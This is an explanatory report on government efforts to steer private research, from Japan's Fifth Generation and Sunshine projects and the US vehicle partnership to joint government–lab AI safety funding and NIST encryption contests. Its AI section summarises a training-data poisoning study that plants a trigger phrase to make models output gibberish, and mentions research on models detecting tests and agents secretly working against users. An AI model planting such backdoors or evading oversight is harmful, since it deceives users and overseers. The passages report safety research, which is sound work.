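The chipmakers in SEMATECH paid for shared research because they all needed better machines. Governments face a harder test when they want research that companies would not choose for themselves. Japan tried this with its Fifth Generation computer project and its Sunshine project on new sources of energy, as did the United States with the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. Companies joined all of these programmes, but joining cost them little. How they spent their own research budgets is better evidence of whether the government redirected their research.

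### The Fifth Generation computer project

In 1981 MITI announced a ten-year plan to develop computers that would understand speech, reason as people do and explain how they reached their conclusions. Its earlier computer projects had mostly helped Japanese companies catch up with IBM, but this time there was no foreign product to match.

The plan combined logic programming with parallel machines. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. From the rule that all birds have feathers and the fact that a sparrow is a bird, it can derive that a sparrow has feathers. Serious problems need a huge number of these steps, and ordinary computers were slow because they did them one at a time. A parallel machine has many processors that work at once, and MITI promised to build one with 1,000.

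Work began in April 1982 at ICOT, a new central laboratory in Tokyo. Eight companies sent researchers: the six computer makers that MITI had grouped in 1971, plus Matsushita and Sharp. MITI had planned for the companies to match its money, but *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) reports that they did not. The government spent about 54 billion yen over the ten years. This paid for even the companies' own researchers, and a substantial part went to the companies as research contracts.

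Ray cites the business scholar Michael Cusumano, who found that only the company making the hardware showed any enthusiasm. Yet the eight rivals accepted a shared laboratory more easily than the members of the VLSI project had. Ray suggests this was probably because the research was too far from any product for them to worry about giving away secrets. Easy cooperation may therefore be a sign that companies see little commercial value in a project.

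In 1992 ICOT showed its results at an international conference. Its three largest machines had 256 processors each. MITI extended the project, first to reach 1,000 processors and then to rewrite the software for ordinary computers. The project ended in March 1995. Ray reports some notable technical achievements but a growing gap between ICOT's research and what the companies needed. NEC sold one product from the project, a system for managing airline crews, but it used conventional technology from the first phase. At the 1992 exhibition NEC left its logo off its equipment so that the public would not associate the company with the project.

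The project also could not change course. By the mid-1980s other approaches outside ICOT's plan looked more promising, including neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI models. Ray quotes an article in *Nature*, which argued that MITI had to keep trying to build a 1,000-processor machine because it had told the finance ministry it would. By contrast, a laboratory in Munich shifted its emphasis as circumstances changed. Three European computer makers, ICL, Bull and Siemens, had set it up in 1984 in response to the Japanese plan, without public money. It was about half the size of ICOT and chose more modest projects. But the companies funding it also kept it close to their commercial needs, which a government would not want if it were trying to get other research done.

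In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) concluded that the most important benefit to members was the spread of the knowledge that the project created. Combining the skills of different companies may have mattered less than in the VLSI project. The temporary laboratory also brought researchers together effectively in a country where they rarely changed employers. Even so, Odagiri and colleagues doubted that the project could be a model for later ones.

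Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation project say that critics have judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI meant it mainly as basic research for the benefit of the international community, and never as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is a fair answer to complaints about the lack of products, but it fits less well with MITI's request for matching money, which makes more sense if the ministry expected the companies to benefit. Philip Treleaven, who evaluated the project in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the original plan was its most valuable part, because it gathered expert opinion from around the world and passed it on to Japanese companies.

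The project did poorly as a way of steering private research. The government bought the research it wanted, but there is little sign that the companies moved their own money towards it. The leverage ratio was probably close to zero, unless the companies did related work in their own laboratories that nobody has counted.

### Alvey and the other foreign responses

The Fifth Generation announcement had more effect on foreign governments than on Japanese companies. Ray cites an estimate that some 20 national programmes followed it. The US Defense Department's research agency began a ten-year programme on advanced computing in 1983, and the European Community began one on information technology in 1984. These governments took the plan seriously before it had produced results because MITI's earlier projects appeared to have worked well. Some officials probably also used it to justify spending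 they already favoured, so not every programme that followed can be credited to the announcement.

Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which ran for five years from 1983 and supported about 200 joint projects between companies and universities. It cost £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry £150 million. Each pound of public money therefore drew in at most 75p of private money (a leverage ratio of 0.75), and less if the companies would have spent some of their share on such research anyway. No project received public money until all its partners had agreed who would own the results, so many started late.

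Ray was one of the Alvey programme's official evaluators, who found that it had met research targets and built lasting links between companies and universities. It did much less for British industry, which lost market share during those years while major firms passed into foreign ownership. Some companies had weak links between their laboratories and their factories, and others withdrew from projects when their priorities changed, which left their partners in difficulty. Alvey shows that companies will spend substantial sums on research far from the market when a government pays more than half and requires them to contribute, but it doesn't show that they will use the results.

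### The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles

On 29 September 1993 President Clinton and the heads of Ford, General Motors and Chrysler announced a partnership to develop a family car that could travel about 80 miles on a gallon of fuel, three times as far as a comparable 1994 model. The car also had to match existing models in price, comfort, safety and performance. Each company was to show a concept car in 2000 and a prototype suitable for production by 2004, but none promised to sell one.

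Congress's auditors examined the partnership's funding in GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000). Federal agencies attributed $1.25 billion of research to the partnership between fiscal years 1995 and 1999, or about $250 million a year. They reached that total by relabelling existing programmes rather than adding new money. Of the total, 45% either had only an indirect connection to the partnership's goals or went to research that the partnership did not coordinate.

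The three carmakers had a combined research budget of $18 billion in 1998, about 70 times the annual federal contribution of $250 million. They told GAO that they spent about $980 million a year, or 5% of that budget, on research related to the partnership's goals. The ratio of this spending to the federal contribution, almost 4, is a poor measure of leverage because much of the research was secret work that each company did on its own, and the industry had studied electric cars, fuel cells and lighter materials for years before the partnership. Data from the Department of Energy, which provided about half of the federal money, give a firmer figure. Between 1997 and 1999, industry added about $130 million to the department's projects, while the department spent about $378 million. Even if industry would have spent none of its share without the federal money, the ratio was about 0.3.

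The companies said the partnership had sped up and focused their own efforts. They also valued access to expensive equipment at the national laboratories, such as a reactor that let them study the atomic structure of materials. GAO did not try to determine which improvements came from the federal research.

All three companies had shown their concept cars by March 2000. Chrysler's, a diesel-electric hybrid, could travel up to 72 miles on a gallon. But the companies told GAO they were unlikely to sell such cars soon, because fuel was cheap and Americans increasingly wanted bigger vehicles. Sport utility vehicles and pickup trucks had grown to 46% of new car and light truck sales, according to the National Academies, and the average fuel economy of new vehicles had fallen from 25.9 miles per gallon in 1987 to 24 in 2000. In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced the partnership with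 a programme on hydrogen fuel cells and dropped the plan for production prototypes.

The demand that the car cost no more than an ordinary one also affected the choice of technology. Sperling (2002), in *Transitioning from PNGV to FreedomCAR*, told Congress that this demand had pushed managers towards diesel hybrids. These were a poor use of public research money because they were close to existing products, and their diesel engines made it harder to meet pollution limits. Fuel cells, which were riskier but offered larger public benefits, got less support.

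As hybrids came closer to the market, the American companies shared less and less of what they knew about them. Ford and DaimlerChrysler (Chrysler's successor) also invested more than $1 billion in Ballard, a fuel-cell maker, outside the partnership. A shared programme can therefore lose its most promising subjects to the companies' private laboratories. This suits a government that only wants the technology to reach the market, but it leaves the programme with the work that nobody expects to profit from.

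### Whether the partnership produced the Prius

Toyota began selling the Prius, a hybrid car, in Japan in December 1997, and Honda brought its own hybrid to the United States two years later. In *Updating Automotive Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sperling argues that the American partnership helped cause these launches. On his account, foreign carmakers feared that the world's richest country and three of its largest car companies would develop the dominant technology of the future, so they sped up their own research. The American companies then had to respond. He calls this a boomerang effect. A review committee of the National Academies also credited the partnership's goal with stimulating rapid development around the world.

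The dates only partly fit. In Toyota's *The Story Behind the Birth of the Prius, Part 1* (2017), the engineer Satoshi Ogiso recalls that Toyota's honorary chairman called for a new kind of car in the summer of 1993 and that a study began that September, so the project originated before the American announcement. But the engineers first planned to improve an ordinary engine. Akihiro Wada, the executive in charge of technology, did not tell them to build a hybrid until November 1994, and in 1995 a new president brought the launch forward by a year. Fear of the Americans could have influenced either decision. Ogiso does not mention the partnership, but a company's history of its most famous car would be unlikely to credit a foreign government.

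Toyota may also have had other reasons to develop a hybrid. According to Fortune's *The Birth of the Prius* (2006), it had worked on hybrids for about 20 years and expected oil prices to rise. Wada wanted to double fuel economy because he thought competitors would soon catch up with anything less, but he could have meant any competitor. California had also adopted a rule in 1990 that would require large carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) describes how General Motors and Toyota both developed strategies in response. The partnership may have sped up Toyota's work, but it probably did not lead the company to choose hybrids.

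Developing the Prius cost Toyota an estimated $1 billion, not much less than the federal contribution to the partnership over five years. Toyota also aimed lower. The Prius got about 48 miles per gallon in American tests, compared with the partnership's goal of 80, and it was smaller than Detroit's concept cars. Toyota lost money on the first ones it sold in the United States, but accepted this because it expected to sell many more. By 2005 Americans were buying more than 100,000 a year.

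### The Sunshine project

Japan imported nearly all its oil. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had begun to discuss alternatives by about 1970, as Kuwano, a former president of the electronics company Sanyo, recalls in *Japan's World-Leading Renewable Energy Development*. The 1973 oil crisis made the need urgent, and the Sunshine project, which covered solar power and other substitutes for oil, began the next year. According to Matsumoto in *The Uncertain but Crucial Relationship*, MITI designed the project to link government laboratories, companies and universities.

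In 1993 MITI merged the project with its energy-saving research to form the New Sunshine Programme, which had a budget of about 56 billion yen in 1996, according to IEA's *New Sunshine Programme*. The Fifth Generation project spent about that much over ten years, but the New Sunshine budget funded research on many subjects besides solar cells. In the late 1990s, renewable energy received only about 3% of Japan's public energy research budget, while nuclear power received about three quarters.

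The economist Chihiro Watanabe is the main proponent of the view that this public research drew in much more private research. In *The Interaction between Technology and Economy* (1995), he argues that MITI stimulated companies' own efforts. He treats technical knowledge as something a factory uses alongside labour, capital, materials and energy. To measure it, he takes the previous year's stock of knowledge, subtracts 9.8% for obsolete knowledge and adds the research that companies did about 3.3 years earlier. The delay comes from a 1990 survey in which major Japanese companies reported that their research took 3.3 years on average to reach the market, and basic research 5.6 years. Watanabe uses this measure to estimate how far companies replaced energy with technology when energy became expensive.

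*Industrial dynamism and the creation of a "virtuous cycle"* (2000), by Watanabe and two co-authors, describes such a cycle in solar power. Research makes solar cells cheaper, lower prices enlarge the market, and a larger market gives companies a reason to do more research. A little public money at the beginning could therefore have a large effect, but the cycle can begin only if somebody buys the early, expensive cells. Some buyers needed electricity far from the grid, and in 1980 Sanyo found another use for the cells in pocket calculators. From 1994 the Japanese government also paid part of the cost of putting solar cells on house roofs.

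The main rival explanation is the price of oil. A company that expects oil to stay expensive has good reason to study solar power even without a public programme. Watanabe's own method assumes that companies respond to energy prices, so crediting MITI requires separating its influence from the effect of those prices. This is difficult because the programme began just as oil became expensive. Some Japanese manufacturers had also entered the solar business in the 1960s, before the oil crisis and the Sunshine project.

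But high oil prices cannot be the whole explanation. Oil became cheap again in 1986, yet Japan supported solar research through the Sunshine project for 20 years, and its manufacturers led the industry worldwide until the mid-2000s. Foreign governments also deserve some of the credit. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (2018) attributes cheap solar power to "unintended international cooperation", in which American research for space programmes, the Sunshine project and later German efforts each built on what came before. Calculating a convincing leverage ratio for the Sunshine project would require comparing Japanese companies with those in countries that faced the same oil prices but had smaller public programmes.

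### Whether companies expected to sell the result

Companies put their own money into these subjects when they expected to sell something. Most of the computer makers saw no product in the Fifth Generation project and left the government to pay for it. Solar companies had small markets from the start and could hope for a much larger one. Toyota and the American carmakers are the most useful comparison because they worked on hybrids at the same time. Toyota expected people to buy a very efficient car and spent $1 billion, while the American companies did not and stopped at concept cars. Toyota differed in other ways, such as its long experience selling small cars in a country with expensive fuel, but those differences are a large part of why it expected buyers.

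This could still be partly hindsight. Companies are more likely to remember believing in a product if it succeeded, and Toyota's own sales staff had doubted that anyone would pay extra for a hybrid. Public programmes can also be useful when no product is in sight. The Fifth Generation project trained researchers and spread knowledge, work that companies would have had little reason to pay for.

A government that wants research with public value but little private return should therefore expect to pay for nearly all of it. In the model of a lab's research budget described earlier, such a programme adds research without changing what the company gains from its own next dollar, so the company has no reason to move that dollar. A small private contribution doesn't mean the programme is badly run, because research that attracts plenty of private money may not have needed a public programme. A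 government that pays the whole cost can at least choose the subject, but it needs a way, which MITI lacked, to change that choice when a better approach appears.

Governments can instead create a return where none exists, as California tried to do with its emissions rule and Japan did by subsidising solar roofs. A research partnership can hinder this. The official who led the government's technical side of the vehicle partnership said the industry's main motive was to avoid federal rules on fuel efficiency and emissions. Congress blocked tighter fuel-economy standards for most of those years, so the partnership was not the only reason the standards stayed the same. But it let carmakers show that they were working on the problem while they continued to sell larger vehicles.

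## Joint safety research by governments and AI labs

Since 2023, governments and AI labs have set up several ways to fund or carry out safety research together. These arrangements differ in who chooses the questions, who pays and whose staff do the work.

| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | Who pays | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | A government institute and its advisers | Governments, companies and charities | Mostly outside researchers |
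| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | The new organisation, within a mission set by the government | The government in cash, AI labs in credits and access | Its own staff and partners |
| Joint papers | Both sides | Both sides | Staff from both sides |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | A government institute | Each member, for its own part | Members and government staff |
| AI Safety Fund | An industry body | AI companies and charities | Outside researchers |

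### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies how to make them safer. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Canada's AI safety institute, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it a "funding consortium" in a parliamentary answer (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). It differs from a research consortium like SEMATECH because the companies fund other people's research and need not share their own.

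The AI Security Institute published a research agenda for designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and for stopping systems that do. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute chose areas because it thought safety researchers underrated them. The institute also sorted the questions by discipline so that an economist or a mathematician could find a familiar one. The agenda is most detailed on scalable oversight, or ways for people to check AI work that they could not judge unaided. The institute says this reflects what its own teams and collaborators had studied, not how important the subject is. Applicants could propose other topics, and the institute pointed them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research for ideas.

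By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If all the money went to those 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an expert before a separate panel assessed them.

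Most of the money goes to people outside the labs. Economists Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany has two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Companies may apply too, but the project mainly brings more people into the field and does little to redirect lab staff. Recruiting from other disciplines also makes the grants less likely to bid up the pay of existing specialists.

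The institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026. By August it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, but expected to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). Without a regular programme, a university has little reason to hire permanent staff in the subject.

### How much private money the project drew in

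The backers have published only three of their contributions: OpenAI's £5.6 million, Amazon's offer of up to £5 million in cloud credits, and C$1 million (a little over half a million pounds) from the Government of Canada (2025). Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the Canadian money will fund four Canadian projects, which will receive up to C$165,000 a year each.

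Because the British government's share is unpublished, outsiders cannot calculate the leverage ratio. Excluding Amazon's credits, each public pound would have come with 26p of private money if everything except OpenAI's grant were public, or about £1.52 if only half of the rest were public. Both figures would overstate the government's leverage if the private backers would have paid for safety research anyway. OpenAI's grant was about 0.02% of its 2025 costs and could have come from an existing safety budget. Grants also cover all of a project's eligible costs, so recipients do not have to add their own money, whereas companies in Britain's Alvey programme did.

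It is also unclear how much of the research would have happened without the funding. According to *Grants*, the AI Security Institute asks applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund for research that would not otherwise happen. Its five published criteria for the Alignment Project include relevance and feasibility but not this requirement. The institute could find out by asking the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down whether they went ahead without the money.

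DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, called the £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. Those trillions are mostly for buildings and chips, so spending on safety research is a fairer comparison. Safety took 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. If it took the same share of the company's research spending in 2026, that would be about $1.2 billion, and the whole Alignment Project, at about $36 million, would equal 3% of that. This is still very little, but most of the project's researchers work on theory, which needs less computing than experiments on the largest models.

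### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a much larger arrangement. It will put £100 million into the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit that will use AI to detect new biological threats early and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will contribute scientists to joint projects, but the government has not put a price on their time.

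Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government did not name a director, a site or a start date for the lab, or say how many years the £100 million would cover. The government set the first two tasks itself, and a scientific advisory committee will advise on the rest.

Only part of this work is safety research. Better detection and faster vaccines would reduce the harm if someone used AI to make a biological weapon, but they would also help against natural diseases. The Biosecurity Lab will mostly apply existing models to biology. An AI lab that gives away credits does not have to reassign any of its own researchers, although providing Anthropic's technical support and Google DeepMind's scientists could require reassigning some.

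### How to value credits

A credit lets the recipient use a company's models or computers up to a set value. It can be worth much less to the recipient or the company than the same amount of cash.

The main cost to the company is computing, and Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit for this. Its operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion, of which $9.74 billion went on research and development. The remaining $7.3 billion or so, which includes the cost of serving customers, was about 45% of revenue, so a pound's worth of use cost Anthropic at most about 45p on average. Unused credits cost the company nothing, but if it has no spare capacity, free use displaces paying customers and costs it close to the full price.

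A credit for model access is worth what the recipient would otherwise have spent on that access. If the Biosecurity Lab would have spent £30 million on it, the first £30 million of credits frees that cash for salaries and equipment. Further credits pay for model use that the lab did not think worth buying, and they cannot pay a biologist. Access to restricted models can't be valued this way, because a company might not sell it to ordinary customers at any price. Biologists may need such access because normal safeguards block many questions about dangerous germs.

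The choice of method makes a large difference to the leverage ratio:

| Assumption about the companies' contribution | Value | Ratio to £100 million of public money |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, recipient uses all of it | £200 million | 2 |
| 45% of full price, recipient uses all of it | £90 million | 0.9 |
| 45% of full price, recipient uses half of it | £45 million | 0.45 |

In the table, the whole £200 million is counted as credits, and OpenAI's costs are assumed to be similar to Anthropic's. The ratios would be lower if the companies had planned to give the credits away anyway.

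The government used the first method when it announced "up to £300mn". The Alignment Project is stricter with its applicants. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* requires them to list materials from collaborators at cost and bars them from claiming contributions in kind.

Credits are worth most to researchers who need computing power but can't afford it. In the same month, Nvidia pledged compute worth $50 million a year for five years to British academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). That compute may be worth its full price to a university team that could not otherwise run its experiment.

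### Papers by mixed teams

Joint papers come closer to steering, because lab employees put time into them. In October 2025, researchers from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied how many harmful documents an attacker would have to add to a model's training data to give it a hidden weakness. Researchers had often assumed the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

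The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The team did not show that the same holds for much larger models or for more dangerous behaviour.

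Each organisation supplied researchers. The lead author worked at the AI Security Institute, whose team specialised in attacks on AI safeguards, and Anthropic's alignment researchers knew how a lab trains models. Other labs can use the result for free, but Anthropic might have run a similar study alone because it also needs to protect its own models from poisoned data.

The AI Security Institute has since signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind for joint research on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. The company is to share access to its models and data. Agreements like this could redirect some lab effort, but neither side has published how many staff it will assign. The institute also tests models before release, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that labs including OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many of the faults it found.

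### The American consortium

In February 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a consortium with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, universities and campaign groups. Its working groups covered subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-made content.

Members joined through cooperative research and development agreements, which are contracts that American law allows federal laboratories to make with outside partners. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partners. Members therefore paid for their own work and could contribute as little as they chose. With so many members, few would have wanted to share anything commercially valuable. The consortium helped NIST write guidance but has not produced a well-known research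 result.

The government's priorities then changed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias" in models. Three months later the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American government had dropped safety from its consortium within about a year, unlike MITI, which could not abandon its 1,000-processor computer when better ideas appeared. Companies have little reason to build a long research programme around an agenda that the government may abandon after an election.

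### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has no direct government funding, like the two consortia that chipmakers formed for larger wafers. In October 2023, the founders and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic alone would spend that much on research and development in less than five hours.

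The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until the Frontier Model Forum took it over in 2025. In a later round, 11 recipients shared more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is building monitors to catch agents that secretly work against their users. Another, the California Institute of Technology, is developing a way to detect dangerous proteins that imitate others.

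The Forum has probably done more by helping its members share information. In March 2025 it announced that all of them had agreed to exchange information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Sharing can save a company money, as it did for SEMATECH's members, but the company decides whether to spend the savings on more safety research.

### Competition law

Labs compete for the same customers, so an agreement between them can break competition law even if its purpose is safety. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private competition lawsuit normally has to pay three times the damage it caused.

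The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced these risks for joint research, which courts must now judge under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable only for actual damages, provided they stay within what they disclosed. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The law does not give companies immunity, and the government can still sue them.

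The law also generally doesn't protect partners when they exchange information on prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't require, restrict what each sells, or control the research each does outside the venture. The Act should cover three labs that build a shared test for deception, but it probably won't cover an agreement that each will spend 10% of its own research budget on safety, or that none will release a model until it passes the test. Such agreements are not necessarily illegal, but the labs would have to defend them under the ordinary rules. The Act therefore makes it safer for labs to do research together, but not to agree on how each divides its own budget, and that division is what a government would want to change.

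These limits make sense because rivals can also use joint research to slow progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using an agreement on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. Government approval does not fully protect companies either. In 1940 the US Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices, and Japan's Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil refiners in 1984.

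European Union rules automatically exempt joint research between competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Several leading labs together could easily exceed that, and would then have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm.

It is hard to say how much joint safety research competition law prevents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, so the law does not rule out cooperation between close rivals. A lab that would rather keep its methods secret can also use the law as an excuse.

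### Whether companies shape the public agenda

Critics have reasons to worry about the Alignment Project. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. The institute has also hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who may share their former colleagues' views about which problems matter.

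Credits can influence what researchers study without anyone giving an order, because people study the models they can use for free. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. It had just released two such models, and it published a list of promising research directions with the offer (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)).

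The timing makes it less likely that OpenAI bought influence over the British fund. The institute published its agenda in July 2025 and closed applications in September, months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not affect the selection and only allowed the fund to support more proposals that experts had already vetted. It also argues that outsiders should explore ideas that do not fit any one lab's plans. The choice of projects is consistent with this, as one grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who has pressed the labs to spend far more on safety. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, so company ties are not the only possible conflict of interest. Anthropic and Amazon joined before the agenda appeared, but there is no public evidence that either changed it.

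Access gives the labs more influence than money does. OpenAI's grant was about a fifth of the fund, and the government could have replaced it, having announced £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October 2026. But the government cannot buy a substitute for a leading lab's newest model. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported in 2025 that the institute's tests suffered from a lack of direct access to model weights and training data, and that its arrangements with the labs were voluntary. A lab could therefore limit what the institute studies by refusing a request, and officials who want to keep their access might avoid asking questions that would embarrass the lab. Outsiders could better judge how often this happens if the institute published the access requests that labs turned down.

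## Contests, standards and threatened laws as signals to industry

A government can influence research without joining or funding it by sending a signal, which is an act that changes what companies expect the government to buy, require or punish later. Unlike administrative guidance, a signal doesn't require officials to ask any company for anything. Unlike a regulation, it imposes no duty now, so a company can ignore it and accept the risk of being unprepared. A bill is a signal while legislators debate it and becomes a regulation once they pass it. Some signals work partly through customers, as car crash ratings do.

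A company has to judge how likely the government is to follow through on a promise to buy. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would earn $50 million if the government later bought the product. The project is worth starting only if the company thinks the chance of a purchase is above one in five. If managers put the chance at one in ten, even a promise worth $80 million would not be enough.

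Companies have more reason to believe a signal if the government must give something up to send it, because officials who did not mean it would be unlikely to make that sacrifice. The next government cannot simply drop a signed contract or a statute, so these are also more convincing than a speech. Companies have less to guess about if an agency has run the same process before, with published rules and dates.

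### Promised purchases

When the Pentagon wants a new weapon, it often asks several companies for rival designs. The winner can expect much larger orders later, usually without competition, so companies spend their own money on research to improve their chances. In 1988 Frank Lichtenberg, an economist at Columbia University, estimated how much they spent. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, report that he studied 169 American contractors from 1979 to 1984. He compared each company's own research spending with the value of its government contracts, separating those won in competition from the rest.

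Companies that do a lot of research may win more contracts for that reason, so a simple comparison could mislead. Lichtenberg therefore predicted each company's contracts from government purchases of the products that company made. He estimated that an extra dollar of competitive contracts, whether for research or anything else, led a company to spend 54 cents more on its own research. David, Hall and Toole (1999), who reviewed studies of public research funding, concluded that the contracts in Lichtenberg's study worked mainly by raising the sales companies expected. Government contracts had no further positive effect on private research once Lichtenberg allowed for those sales.

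Some of the 54 cents was public money. Contractors could add part of their "independent" research to the overheads they charged the Pentagon, up to a ceiling that the two sides negotiated each year. Nearly every company spent more than its ceiling, but Lichtenberg (1988), in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment*, found that higher spending one year led to a higher ceiling in later years. In the long run, the Pentagon repaid about 37 cents of each additional dollar. If that rate applied to the 54 cents, companies bore about 34 cents.

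The leverage ratio was therefore between about 0.3 and 0.5 if all the contract money counts as public cost. This understates the leverage, because the government also received the equipment it had ordered. The signal itself cost whatever extra the Pentagon paid by promising later orders to the winner instead of reopening the competition, which is much harder to measure.

New technology could also explain part of Lichtenberg's result. A breakthrough in radar might lead the government to buy more radar and companies to study it more, even if neither influenced the other. Belenzon and Cioaca tried to address this in a larger study of American companies between 1980 and 2015. Among other methods, they used the end of the Cold War, a political event that changed what the government bought. They estimated that $10 million in research contracts led companies to spend another $4.7 million of their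 own. This is close to Lichtenberg's figure, although he counted all competitive contracts and they counted only those for research. According to Knott's *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (2025), an older study of the whole American economy found 27 cents of company spending per dollar of research contracts.

Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, also found that the same $10 million led to 3% more scientific papers by company researchers and 10% more renowned scientists on the staff, but no more patents. Companies were therefore paying for early research that they would have had trouble profiting from in an ordinary market. They add that the effect was concentrated in large companies that could also make the final product.

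A company may offer a lot of money for a chance at later orders. In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a Moon lander, for $2.9 billion. Three months later Blue Origin, one of the losing bidders, offered to cover as much as $2 billion of the costs if NASA would let it stay in the competition. NASA did not accept the offer, but it later held another contest, which Blue Origin won.

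### Encryption standards

NIST, the American standards agency, has steered cryptography research for decades without needing to buy anything. US government agencies must use its encryption standards, and so must companies that sell to them. Banks and software makers elsewhere usually adopt the same methods, so a cryptographer whose design becomes a standard can expect it to be used around the world.

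NIST has chosen several of these standards through open contests. It publishes its requirements, anyone may submit a design, and anyone may then try to break the entries. In 1997 it announced a contest for a new general-purpose cipher. It received 15 acceptable designs and in 2000 chose one by two Belgian researchers. A contest for hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint, ran from 2007 to 2012. Because NIST had completed both contests, cryptographers had good reason to believe it would also complete its later work on standards that resist attacks by quantum computers.

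Secure internet connections rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the most important of them. Nobody had built one, but an attacker could record encrypted messages and decrypt them once someone did. NIST therefore wanted the world to change its encryption well before quantum computers arrived, so that any old messages they exposed would no longer be sensitive. It issued a call for new encryption designs in December 2016.

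By the deadline a year later, teams had submitted 82 designs, and NIST accepted 69 into the first round. It did not pay the teams. The companies involved included IBM, Arm and NXP, whose researchers worked with several universities on a design called Kyber. After more than four years of analysis, NIST selected Kyber and three methods for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Releases Four PQC Algorithms For Standardization* (2023). NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

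Much of the useful work consisted of attacks on candidate designs. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The design had survived until the fourth round, and its team included people from Microsoft and Amazon. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had broken HAWK, a candidate in NIST's later contest for additional signature methods. The company said the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

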